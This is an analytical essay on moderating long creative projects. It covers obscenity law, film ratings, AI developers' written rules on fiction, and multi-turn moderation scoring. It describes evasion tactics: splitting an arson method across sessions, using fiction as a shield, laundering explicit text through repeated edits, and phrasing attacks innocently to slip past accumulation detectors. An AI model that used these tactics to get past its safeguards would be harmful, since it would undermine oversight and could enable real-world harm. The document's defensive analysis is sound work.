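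A serial falls between a passage and a whole work, because its readers get one instalment at a time. Famous Trials' *The Two Ulysses Trials* recounts how an American court convicted the two publishers of *The Little Review*, a literary magazine that had printed *Ulysses* in episodes. The complete novel later won in a different court. The courts and laws differed, so the outcomes are not directly comparable, but the judges in the first case could not have weighed episodes that had not yet appeared. Similarly, a chatbot writing scene 12 cannot weigh a scene 38 that does not exist yet.

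*R v Smith* (2012) is a closer precedent for role-play, and a less favourable one. The defendant had exchanged fantasies about the sexual abuse of children with an unidentified person online, and there was no evidence that either intended to act on them. The prosecution treated each message he sent as a separate article, rather than treating the log of the whole conversation as one. The Court of Appeal confirmed that publishing to one person can be enough for the offence. If each message is an article, taking the article "as a whole" means reading all of that message but not the rest of the role-play.

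This would be a poor model for a 300-turn campaign with a continuing plot, because a turn in which the villain threatens someone may make no sense without the ten turns before it. The case also does not establish that sending a message to a chatbot counts as publishing it, because Smith wrote to another person.

Under the 1959 Act, one obscene item makes the whole magazine obscene. A moderator need not copy this rule in full, because a chatbot can refuse one turn and continue the campaign.

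English obscenity law can also reach beyond sex. In the 1960s a court held that a book describing the pleasant effects of drugs could be obscene because readers might be tempted to try them, and Ormerod and Laird think that material with a tendency to induce violence could be obscene too. The judgement of a whole work can still depend heavily on its likely readers. In their example, a book is obscene when a bookseller supplies it to a club for 14-year-olds but perhaps not when he sells it to a working men's club.

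### School libraries and the return of the passage

Judging books by individual passages has returned to American school libraries. A 2023 Florida law gives parents the right to read aloud from a challenged book at a school board meeting. If the board stops them because the content is pornographic, the schools must stop using the book. The law also allows a book to be removed because it describes sexual conduct, without requiring anyone to consider the rest of the text.

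Publishers and authors challenged the law in *Penguin Random House v. Gibson*. In August 2025 a federal trial judge ruled that the ban on describing sexual conduct was unconstitutionally broad, partly because it applied regardless of a book's value as a whole. Florida appealed, and the appeal was still pending at the end of 2025.

Another line of cases could make the choice between passages and whole works irrelevant. *Little v. Llano County* concerned a public library in Texas, not a school. In May 2025, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that readers cannot challenge a library's removal of books by claiming a constitutional right to receive information. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. Where the ruling applies, readers cannot use that claim to make a library weigh the whole book before removing it.

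### One severe scene, the tone and the series

Film and television raters decide who a work is suitable for, not whether it may exist, so a severe scene can raise a film's age rating and leave the film intact. Qiao and Pope (2022), in *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, trace the American system to 1968, when the film industry's trade association introduced four categories, from general audiences to one that excluded everyone under 16. The categories have changed since, but raters still consider violence, language, drugs, nudity and sex.

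Some American film rating rules depend on a single moment. One use of a strong sexual swear word as an expletive normally means at least a PG-13 rating, which warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. A second use normally means an R, which requires anyone under 17 to come with an adult. But the raters, who have watched the whole film, can choose PG-13 by a two-thirds vote if they think most parents would accept the words in context.

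The British Board of Film Classification, which rates films in the United Kingdom, may also give a film a higher rating because of its dark or unsettling tone, even if each violent moment would be acceptable at a lower rating. Similarly, a creative project can fail as a whole even if every output passes, although the board's concern is distress to younger viewers rather than misuse.

American television networks usually rate each episode of a series separately, so a mild comedy can have one episode with a stronger rating. But a British box set carries the highest rating of anything inside it. Rating each episode gives viewers more precise information about the one they are about to watch. A single rating makes sense for a box set because a family buys it once and may watch the episodes in any order.

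For the thriller, a service could use the first method and rate scene 23 as violent while keeping the other scenes at a lower rating. But an age rating only works if the service knows roughly how old its user is, and it doesn't stop an adult who wants a method for arson.

### Early attempts to rate works by computer

Researchers tried to automate such ratings before chatbots could read whole novels. Their accuracy figures are outdated, but their difficulties with labels and units of text are still relevant.

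Raimondo and Rudzicz (2016), in *Sex, drugs, and violence*, studied excerpts from Wattpad, a site where people publish their own stories. The excerpts averaged about 930 words on the main site and 1,600 in its section for mature readers. Three people rated each of more than 1,000 excerpts for sex, violence and substance abuse on a four-point scale. The researchers then trained topic models, which infer themes from words that tend to occur together and represent each text as a mixture of those themes.

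The best recall for sexual content was 96%, meaning that the model found nearly all the labels that raters had applied. But only 32% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it correctly withheld a label just 10% of the time, so it would mark almost everything. The raters also barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.17 for violence, 0.13 for sex and 0.01 for substance abuse, which makes a model's score against their labels hard to interpret.

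Later work moved from excerpts to complete scripts. Zhang, Shafaei and colleagues (2021), in *From None to Severe*, used only a film's dialogue, around 10,000 words on average, to predict how severe its content was. The labels came from users of the film database IMDb, who had rated sex, violence, profanity, substance use and frightening scenes as none, mild, moderate or severe.

The best-performing model first turned each line of dialogue into a list of numbers that represented its meaning. It then processed the lines in sequence, forwards and backwards, so that each line's representation also reflected its neighbours. Finally, it kept only the highest value that each learned feature reached anywhere in the script, and used those values to predict the severity level. This design takes context into account and preserves a strong signal from one scene, however many quiet scenes surround it.

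The model averaged about 52 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses and counts every severity level equally. It scored 63 on profanity and 46 on sex. Swearing appears in the dialogue, but a sex scene may have no dialogue. The model rated substance use in *A Clockwork Orange* as mild, while viewers had rated it moderate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that novelists and screenwriters could use such a tool to check their work at any stage, which would leave the writer to decide what to do about the rating.

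Qiao and Pope tested models on fan fiction from Archive of Our Own, a site where writers rate their own stories. They cut the stories into pieces and gave each piece the rating of the whole story. With pieces of five or ten sentences, no model scored above 0.4 out of 1 on a similar measure. When they simplified the task to separating stories for general audiences from the rest, the best score rose to 0.685, with pieces of sixty sentences. Longer pieces generally helped, though the gains shrank.

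Giving each piece its story's rating probably limited these scores. An explicit story can open with ten sentences about breakfast, and a model that correctly calls them harmless is marked wrong. The story writers' ratings were also a problem. Qiao and Pope read 20 stories marked for general audiences and judged 15 unsuitable, though they acknowledged that they were not professional raters.

Current language models can read far longer texts, so these scores do not show what a moderator could achieve today. Even with better models, though, anyone who tests a filter on novels still has to determine whether a "violent" label describes the whole book or a single page, and whether readers agree on the label.

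### Where the comparison with AI fails

The judges in the *Ulysses* case had the whole book, and they treated critics' views of it as persuasive evidence. When the novelist asks for Ruddock's letter in scene 12, scene 38 hasn't been written. An outline, if there is one, can show that the shopkeeper is supposed to testify, but writers change outlines and abusers can invent them. Any judgment of the whole work at that point is partly a prediction, and the model must make a new one for every scene.

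A chatbot's decision can also change the work being judged, whereas a court that clears or bans a finished novel leaves the text the same. If the chatbot refuses to write the letter, the shopkeeper has less reason to testify, and the novelist may have to rebuild the plot. A later reviewer would then be judging a book that the refusal had helped shape.

A draft is also usually private. Under the 1959 Act, making an obscene article is not in itself an offence. The main offences are publishing it and having it in order to publish it for gain. Ormerod and Laird contrast the English *Smith* case with *Sharpe* (2001), in which Canada's Supreme Court protected imaginative works that people had created for themselves, because of their "intensely private, expressive nature". They suggest that the difference lies in whether the material is passed to someone else. The tests for obscenity rely on an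 average person or a likely readership, and an unfinished manuscript may have no reader except its author, which weakens the case for judging it by its effect on the public. This reasoning doesn't apply to the arsonist, who can use the material without showing it to anyone.

The American free-speech cases limit what governments may ban, and they do not oblige a private company that runs a chatbot to help write anything. Because a refusal carries no fine or prison sentence, the company has a reason to refuse with less certainty than a criminal trial requires. But a novelist whose scene is refused often has nobody to appeal to, while Kois could take his case to the Supreme Court.

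A model helping to write a book has choices that a court does not, because a judge must generally clear or condemn a finished book. The model can write the warehouse fire in scene 23, with the man trapped inside and Ruddock watching from the street, and leave out the details that would let someone repeat it.

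## What AI developers' written rules say about fiction

OpenAI's written rules, the Model Spec, similarly distinguish between a crime in a story and a method someone could use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec its formal framework for how models behave. The version of 27 October 2025 sets out the clauses on fiction in detail (OpenAI, 2025), but OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since. It added principles for under-18s in December 2025, changed them in August 2026, and reorganised the whole text around five values on 29 October 2026, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He was judging the whole document, so individual clauses about fiction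 may still have changed.

The Spec also describes an aim. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

### Five levels of authority

Every instruction to an OpenAI model has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Who sets it | What can override it | Example in fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing | No sexual content involving minors |
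| System | OpenAI, in the Spec, its policies or a system message | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages | Limits on erotica and extreme gore |
| Developer | A company that builds on the model, or a default in the Spec | The levels above | An app's instruction to stay in a fantasy setting |
| User | The person writing, or a default in the Spec | The levels above; an explicit request lifts a default | No gratuitous abuse unless the user asks for it |
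| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Any instruction, or context alone | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

These levels determine how far a creative project can change the rules. Ruddock can swear without the novelist's explicit permission, because context, including a user's history, can override a guideline. He can insult the shopkeeper if the novelist asks for it. But no outline, however detailed, can override a system or root rule. A company that runs a role-play service on OpenAI's models can't allow erotica for its customers either, because only OpenAI can change a system-level rule.

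Under the October 2025 rules, quoted text and attached files count as information and carry no authority by themselves. If the novelist includes an outline containing the line "write scene 12 without restraint", the model should treat that line as information about the plan, unless the novelist's own message tells it to follow the outline. The model's earlier replies have no authority either and should not influence how it interprets higher-level rules, so a brutal scene 11 does not set a precedent for scene 12.

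### Explicit scenes and the exception for art

OpenAI restricts erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, and extreme gore, but makes an exception for scientific, historical, news, and "artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". Most violence in the thriller doesn't need the exception. The death in the warehouse would need it only if the description became extremely gory.

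The exception for artistic contexts is harder to apply to sex scenes. A novel is an artistic context in any ordinary sense, but in OpenAI's own example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply keeps the tension while leaving out explicit detail. That request was also for fiction, so calling something a story can't be enough to qualify for the exception. The rule doesn't define what would be enough.

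On one possible reading, which follows the *Miller* test, the model judges whether the work as a whole has serious value. A single explicit scene in a forty-scene thriller then has a stronger case for being allowed than the train story, whose point is the sex. But the model can apply this test only if it has access to the rest of the book. If the novelist opens a new session and asks for the scene without the outline, the request looks just like the one for the train story. The word "contexts" could refer to a paragraph, a conversation or a book, so the clause leaves open which of these to judge.

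### What a fictional frame does not unlock

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules puts only sexual content involving minors in its strictest category. The ban applies whether the content is "fictional or real". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests a sexual story about a school pupil and a teacher. The model refuses and offers a story about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail. Because this is a hard limit, it applies to each output separately rather than to the work as a whole.

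OpenAI puts dangerous instructions in a second category, called restricted content. The model must not give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. OpenAI allows only one exception based on context, for editing a user's own text. The model can give an overview of methamphetamine and its dangers, but not a recipe with quantities, temperatures and times. Under this rule, scene 23 can include the fire but not a working method for starting it.

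The rule's wording is easiest to apply to a single output. The arsonist from the first section asks for a line or two at a time, and one line about timing may be neither detailed nor actionable. The rule leaves open whether forty such lines together count as "steps".

A separate rule on illicit behaviour depends on what the user reveals. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre should get the formula, but someone who asks for help building the bomb, and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives, should be refused. The requested output is the same in both cases, so applying the rule means judging at least the whole exchange. If an arsonist mentions a real building on Monday and asks about timing in a new session on Thursday, the rule doesn't specify whether Monday's remark still counts.

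When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should typically assume good intentions and help. OpenAI also tells it never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Novelists therefore don't have to explain their intent before every violent scene, but the model can't decide whether to refuse by asking if Ruddock is a character, which would be the simplest way to find out. It may still ask about the plot in order to write it well.

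OpenAI's clause on hateful content suits journalism and teaching better than fiction. It permits depictions "from an objective point of view" if the context is critical, analytical or otherwise educational. OpenAI wants to prevent content that endorses or legitimises hateful views. A novel that quotes a racist sheriff to condemn him does neither, but the sheriff's dialogue is not objective.

### Editing a scene the model may not write

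The exception for editing applies only when the user includes the text itself in the request, not just a title or a link. The model may then translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or format the text, or improve its grammar, even if the result would normally break the rules on restricted or sensitive content. It must draw only on what the user supplied, and may not add disallowed material, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details.

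Suppose the novelist wants an explicit love scene between two adults and writes a draft.

| Request | October 2025 rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write the scene in explicit detail | Probably a non-explicit version | The train example, although the exception for art might apply |
| Correct the grammar of the draft | Yes | The material is already the novelist's |
| Translate the draft into Spanish | Yes | Same |
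| Fill a gap marked "more here" with explicit detail | No | The model would add sensitive material |
| Correct the grammar, with one lover aged 16 | No | The ban on sexual content involving minors also covers editing |

OpenAI justifies the exception on the grounds that it makes little difference, because the user already has the text and many other tools can spell-check or translate it. This reasoning fails when an edit makes the text more dangerous. If scene 23 describes a fire-setting method that contains a mistake, the model may fix the punctuation but should not correct the method.

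The exception doesn't clearly cover or exclude line editing. It permits paraphrase, but a good editor changes words for effect, and a stronger verb in a love scene may also be more explicit. The exception doesn't specify how much stronger the new wording can be before it counts as new material.

The rule applies to each exchange separately, since the model only has to compare the pasted text with its own version. This makes the rule unusually dependable over a long project, because the novelist should get the same answer in a new conversation as in an old one. It is less useful in role-play, where the model's reply is usually the scene itself and the player has no draft to submit.

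The exception has a gap because it doesn't require anyone to trace which words were originally the novelist's. Suppose each edit makes the scene slightly more explicit and the novelist pastes the result into the next session as the new draft. After ten rounds, the text may contain a good deal that the model would have refused to write at the start.

### How much of the past OpenAI's models should consider

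The October 2025 version defines a model's input as a conversation, which is a list of messages. It also tells the model to interpret instructions in light of context, including "user history if available". Within a conversation, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if they conflict. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant, while considering the time between messages. An old instruction may therefore carry less weight when a novelist returns to the same conversation after two weeks.

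A conversation can also become too long for the model to process in full. ChatGPT then cuts the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI warns that users may not know which parts remain. ChatGPT could cut an outline pasted in at the start while the novelist still relies on it.

The version of 29 October 2026 gives context more prominence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should shape the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. This comes closer to judging a whole project, because memories can carry information between sessions, but a model that understands a writer's intentions would still have to decide which sessions belong to one book.

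The October 2025 version relies on enforcement outside the conversation for misuse that the model can't recognise. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it may describe common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper, and OpenAI treats that deception as misuse by a person, for which it can act against the account. A fictional frame can be used to deceive the model in the same way, and the rules again address the conversation and the account but not the project as a whole.

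### A thousand people sending the same message

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on detailed rules. It sets a few absolute limits, including one on child sexual abuse material. For most other creative requests, Claude is meant to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone is using it "as a shield". The constitution has no separate list of artistic exceptions, and both the writer's purpose and the danger of the material affect how Claude should respond.

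The constitution suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so it should choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt people. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer can do little damage.

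A simple formula captures much of this reasoning, though it isn't Anthropic's. Let q be the share of senders with a harmful aim, b the average benefit of an answer to each of the others, and h the average extra harm each harmful sender could do with it. Answering is the better policy if

(1 − q)b > qh.

If 10 of the 1,000 senders have a harmful aim, answering is better as long as the harm from each misuse (h) is less than 99 times the benefit to each of the other senders (b). Ruddock's letter probably meets this condition, because an extortionist can write a threat without help and the novelist needs the letter for the plot. A tested method for burning down a warehouse probably doesn't, because one misuse could kill someone and the other 990 senders lose little if the scene works without the method. Claude can also write the scene and leave out the method, which keeps most of the benefit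 and removes most of the harm.

The unit being judged is a message in its context, and context changes who the imagined senders are. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 imagined senders are writers and 10 want to burn down a real building. If half the writers paste in an outline but only one of the arsonists does, the messages with outlines come from 495 writers and one arsonist, and the share of arsonists falls from 1% to 0.2%. If all ten arsonists paste one in, the share rises to 2%, which makes an outline a slight warning sign. How much a project's history should reassure Claude depends on how hard it is to fake. Six weeks of consistent drafts are harder to fake than a paragraph of plot summary, though a patient user could do it.

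The constitution also says that thinking in policies helps when users split a harmful task into small, innocent-looking pieces. In the arson example, thousands of novelists might ask how a character gives himself time to leave a building, but far fewer would also need working answers about materials and how to mislead investigators. Because the people who might send the whole series differ from those who might send any one question, Claude should choose a policy for the series.

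This advice is the closest either company's rule comes to judging accumulated content, and it would apply to a novel as well as to a chemistry problem. It works only if Claude can see the pieces together. If a user spreads them over twenty sessions and Claude sees one session at a time, Claude is back to judging separate messages. The advice doesn't specify how far back Claude should look, or how to weigh a long record of harmless scenes against a few suspicious ones.

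### Outputs at Google, uses at xAI

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app focus on what the model produces. Gemini "should not generate outputs" that sexualise children, or that encourage or enable dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm, such as guides for building weapons. The rules also cover violence and gore. This wording implies that each output is judged separately. The phrase "real-world harm" leaves room for a fictional arson, since a vivid description of a fire doesn't enable anyone to start one. But the clause on dangerous activities leaves unclear how to treat twenty outputs that are each acceptable but together amount to a guide.

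xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* of December 2024, which the company has since replaced, put the emphasis on people's conduct. Users of its chatbot Grok were free to use the service as they saw fit if they obeyed the law, did no harm and respected the company's guardrails. The policy banned using the service or its outputs to promote or engage in illegal activities, and violations could cost users their accounts. A rule about use could cover a whole project, because burning down a building is a harmful use of forty answers however harmless each one looks. But use often happens after the conversation ends, where a model can't observe it. The broad terms also gave a novelist little help in predicting whether Grok would write a particular scene.

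### Separate rules for under-18s

The user's age can change the rules for the same story. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse, among other things, to take part in "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" with these users.

This rule depends on the form of the writing as well as its content. A 16-year-old who asks for a prose chapter in which Ruddock threatens a shopkeeper isn't obviously asking for immersive role-play. The request looks much more like immersive role-play if the same teenager plays the shopkeeper while the model speaks as Ruddock. Many projects move between the two forms, for example when a writer improvises dialogue with a character and then turns it into a chapter. The summary of the rule doesn't specify when collaboration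 becomes immersion, or how much violence makes a role-play violent.

OpenAI went further in August 2026. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of ChatGPT for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. This version also should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These limits concern the relationship between ChatGPT and the teenager, and it is unclear whether they also cover a love letter from one character to another. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported in October that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, had tested the new version and found that it failed in five key areas. Teenagers may therefore get less protection than the written rules describe.

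The age estimate applies to the account, so it affects every project on it. If the system wrongly estimates in week five that the novelist is 17, the thriller comes under stricter rules even though nothing in the book has changed. Two co-authors of different ages could also get different answers about the same chapter.

### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to loosen the rules for adults at about the time it tightened them for teenagers. Users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec appeared in May 2024, and in the October 2025 version OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that the mode was due in the first quarter of 2026 and would offer erotica to verified adults.

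OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. But OpenAI told reporters that it was concentrating on other products, according to TechSpot. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that the existing limits on erotic content remained.

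An adult mode would have made the user's verified age matter more than a scene's artistic purpose. For explicit scenes between adults, that is easier to apply than the exception for art, because the model would not have to determine whether a request belongs to a serious novel. Without an adult mode, a novelist who wants an explicit scene must show that the context is artistic, or write the scene themselves and ask for a copy-edit.

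## Scoring a project as it accumulates

The companies' written rules leave open how far back a model should look, but the designers of moderation software have to decide, because they must choose which text the software checks and what kind of verdict it returns. There are five main designs, shown here as they would work on the thriller.

| Design | What it reads when scene t arrives | What it produces | Reading cost for forty scenes |
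|---|---|---|---|
| New item given the history | Scenes 1 to t | A verdict on scene t | 820 scene-readings |
| Full transcript | Scenes 1 to t | A verdict on the whole text so far | 820 scene-readings |
| Running score | Scene t and one stored number | An updated number | 40 scene-readings |
| Compressed history | A much shorter version of scenes 1 to t | A verdict on the whole text so far | 820 readings of short texts |
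| Summaries of summaries | Each scene once, then all the summaries | A report on the project | 40 scene-readings, plus the summaries |

The first two designs take the same text as input but judge different things. If scene 23 contains a working method for arson and scene 24 is a quiet breakfast, a classifier that judges the new item should pass scene 24, while one that judges the full transcript should still flag the transcript because it contains the method.

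Most of the main studies of these designs tested their systems on short conversations in which an attacker, often another model, tries to extract something forbidden. None tested them on novels or role-play campaigns.

### Reading everything so far

Guard models get worse at finding unsafe content as texts get longer, so giving one the whole transcript may not be the safest choice. *LongGuard* (2026) tested guard models on texts of about 250 to 32,000 tokens. Over that range, the share of unsafe content they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while their accuracy on safe content fell by about one point.

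Detection fell mainly because the unsafe material was diluted. Padding a text with harmless material hurt detection much more than making it equally long by repeating the unsafe part. The guards caught 73.7% of cases when at least half of the prompt was unsafe, but 31.7% when less than 0.5% was.

If the thriller's scenes average 1,500 words, the book has 60,000 words, and a two-line detail about starting a fire is well under 0.1% of it. A guard model may therefore be more likely to miss that detail when it reads the entire book than when it reads only scene 23.

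A long history can also cause a moderator to block acceptable writing. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a guard model to score replies in conversations of up to 101 messages, and cautions that an increasingly hostile context may influence the scores. Twenty dark scenes could similarly lead a guard model to rate a mild scene that follows as worse than it is.

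*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) measured false alarms on 587 harmless conversations chosen to be difficult. A detector that judged whole conversations wrongly flagged 120 of them (20.4%). Some of the conversations shared much of their wording with real attacks, as a crime novel does with real crime, and a cruder score based on risky vocabulary flagged 84.4% of those.

### How a running score works

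A running score avoids rereading. The system stores one number and updates it after each item:

R_t = aR_(t−1) + s_t

Here s_t is the risk score of item t, R_t is the running score after that item, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the previous running score carries over. The running score starts at zero. If a = 0, the system judges each item separately, and if a = 1, it adds up the scores of all items so far.

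Suppose a = 0.9, every scene in the thriller scores 0.3, and the system flags the project when the running score passes 2.

| After scene | Score of that scene | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.95 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 2.06 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2.64 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 2.96 |

The system flags the book at scene 11, although no scene is worse than the first. For a constant score s, the formula simplifies to

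R_t = s(1 − aᵗ) / (1 − a),

which here is 3(1 − 0.9ᵗ). It gets ever closer to 3, and passes 2 once 0.9ᵗ drops below one third, which first happens at t = 11.

This rule penalizes length. A ten-scene story with the same content is never flagged, while the forty-scene novel stays above the threshold for its last thirty scenes. The rule also penalizes consistently dark work. With a = 0.9, a constant scene score leads to a running score ten times as high, so any project that stays above 0.2 per scene will eventually pass the threshold of 2. For a long book, this in effect limits the typical scene to 0.2, which is far stricter than the thresholds that filters often apply to single items.

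Low but persistent scores are normal in some genres. *Rushes* (2026), which presents a dataset of interactive adventure stories, ran 3,982 generated texts through Microsoft's content filter. The filter gave 31.5% of them a violence score above zero, mostly a severity of 2 (28.7% of all texts), which the researchers considered consistent with ordinary genre fiction. If the severity-2 texts were spread evenly through a long story, they alone would bring a running score with a = 0.9 to about 5.7, nearly as high as the severity of 6 that the filter gave to only 0.05% of the texts.

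The rule that would flag the novelist also misses some abuse. In an otherwise harmless project, one scene with the maximum score of 1 only raises the running score to 1, and it takes three such scenes in a row to pass the threshold of 2. An arsonist who asks a question scoring 0.3 in every second scene, with harmless scenes in between, never gets above about 1.6 and so would not be flagged.

### Maximum, change and average

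Other rules combine the same item scores differently. In this comparison, the maximum rule flags any scene that scores at least 0.7. The change rule flags any scene that scores at least 0.35 above the average score of the first five scenes.

| Invented forty-scene project | Maximum | Running score above 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scene scores 0.3 | No flag | Flag at scene 11 | No flag |
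| Scores climb evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 | No flag | Flag at scene 20 | Flag at scene 38 |
| One late scene scores 0.9, the rest 0 | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| Every second scene scores 0.3, the rest 0 | No flag | No flag | No flag |

The maximum rule is equivalent to moderating each item separately. The change rule allows a book that is dark throughout but flags one that builds to a violent climax, as many thrillers do, and the scores alone can't show whether a rise comes from the plot or from misuse. A related method from factory quality control adds up only the amount by which each measurement exceeds its normal level. If 0.3 is the normal score for a thriller, a book that stays at that level adds nothing to the total, but an arsonist posing as a thriller writer gets the same allowance.

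An average avoids the length problem. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that if every turn has the same score, any weighted average equals that score, however many turns there are. Corll regards this as a defect, because a persistent attacker can look no worse than someone who sends a single suspicious message. For a novelist it is an advantage, because forty scenes at 0.3 still average 0.3.

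Corll's alternative starts with the highest score of any turn and adds 0.45 times the share of turns with a score above zero, plus bonuses for rising scores, repetition and a mix of suspicious patterns. It blocks a conversation at 0.7. A conversation that scores 0.3 on every turn gets 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, so the formula blocks it regardless of its length. The result is sensitive to small changes in the settings. When Corll raised the multiplier from 0.375 to 0.400, the share of attacks detected rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because every attack that steadily scored 0.3 crossed the threshold, as would any harmless conversation with the same scores.

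The repetition bonus is a particular problem for writers. It is worth 0.7, enough to block a request by itself, and it applies when at least three consecutive pairs of longer user messages have similar wording. A novelist who asks for the same scene four times with small changes could trigger it.

Of these studies, Corll's test comes closest to providing evidence on fiction. The formula detected 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,000 real WildChat conversations. The false alarms included role-play set-ups such as "you are now in character as" and creative writing with authority figures. Corll does not report a separate rate for fiction. The test also used only conversations in which WildChat had marked no turn as toxic, which excludes much dark fiction. We estimate from Gupta and colleagues' published counts that roughly a quarter of the remaining conversations were fiction.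 If all 121 false alarms were among those, the formula would have wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the fiction conversations.

The attackers in Corll's test tried to manipulate the model with telltale phrases, such as an instruction to switch to developer mode. The formula detected none of the attacks in two other collections, where attackers used innocent-sounding language. It would probably miss the arsonist's questions too.

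A history-conditioned score can't go in the table, because it depends on the text and not just on earlier numbers. A model that has read the outline could give each scene of the steady thriller a low score, and give the arsonist's twentieth question a high one once the answers begin to form a method. Of these rules, only this one could tell the two apart for the right reason, but it relies entirely on how well the model reads a long text.

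Choosing the threshold more carefully does not remove that dependence. *Conf-Guard* (2026) scores the conversation after each turn and stops it when the score crosses a threshold calibrated on malicious conversations. This guarantees a limit on the share of attacks that succeed, if new attacks resemble the ones used for calibration. There is no such guarantee for the number of legitimate conversations the system stops, which depends on the quality of the scores.

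### The conversational risk accumulation framework

Mishra and colleagues, who defined conversational risk accumulation, also built a system to detect it. The system runs alongside ordinary filters and calculates three signals after every turn.

- *Drift* measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening. The system converts the opening and a summary of the current state into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares them.
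- *Accumulated information* measures how much the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive facts weigh more, and the signal grows faster as a profile nears completion.
- *Falling resistance* measures whether the model's refusals and hedges have become rarer, usually over the last six turns.

All three can give false alarms on a novel. The courtroom in scene 38 is very different from the opening chapter. A good character sheet is a detailed profile of a person, and Ruddock's letter even names a child's school. If the model hedges about the first violent scene and writes later ones without hedging, its resistance appears to fall.

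The simplest version of the system adds up the signals with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Mishra and colleagues tested it on artificial eight-turn sessions, half of them harmful and half harmless "twins" on the same topics. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful session scores higher than a random harmless one, was only 0.598, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It did worst on sessions about gathering personal information, partly because harmless sessions about famous people such as Marie Curie contained more names and places than the harmful ones. A historical novel could be misjudged for the same reason.

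A small neural network, CRA-Net, did much better by learning how the signals develop over a session. It scored 0.993, but only 0.829 when the researchers had a language model paraphrase the test sentences, which suggests that it had partly memorised their wording. A variant, CRA-Net DA, whose training discourages it from relying on features of one type of attack, scored 0.919 on both the original and paraphrased sentences.

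The false-alarm rates on ordinary conversations are less reassuring. The researchers ran the system on about 1,000 chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared, after removing chats with known unsafe keywords. These are some of the results:

| Scorer | Source of the threshold | Threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Older attack dataset | 0.018 | 100% (of 120 chats) |
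| Weighted sum | Paraphrased sessions, three attack types | 0.643 | 0% |
| CRA-Net | Paraphrased sessions, three attack types | 0.643 | 20% |
| CRA-Net DA | Paraphrased sessions, three attack types | 0.697 | 0% |
| CRA-Net | Paraphrased sessions, five attack types | 0.509 | 80% |
| CRA-Net DA | Paraphrased sessions, five attack types | 0.476 | 100% |
| CRA-Net DA | The ShareGPT chats themselves | 0.492 | 0% |

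In the last two rows, raising the threshold by 0.016 takes the false-alarm rate from 100% to zero, because the ordinary chats all score within that narrow band. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same chats on which they measured false alarms, which partly explains the zero. They recommend this setting because it still caught every harmful session in their artificial test set. But if novels score even slightly higher than ordinary chats, the system could flag most of them. The paper's text and table give conflicting rates for two other settings, including 0% and 60% for one of them.

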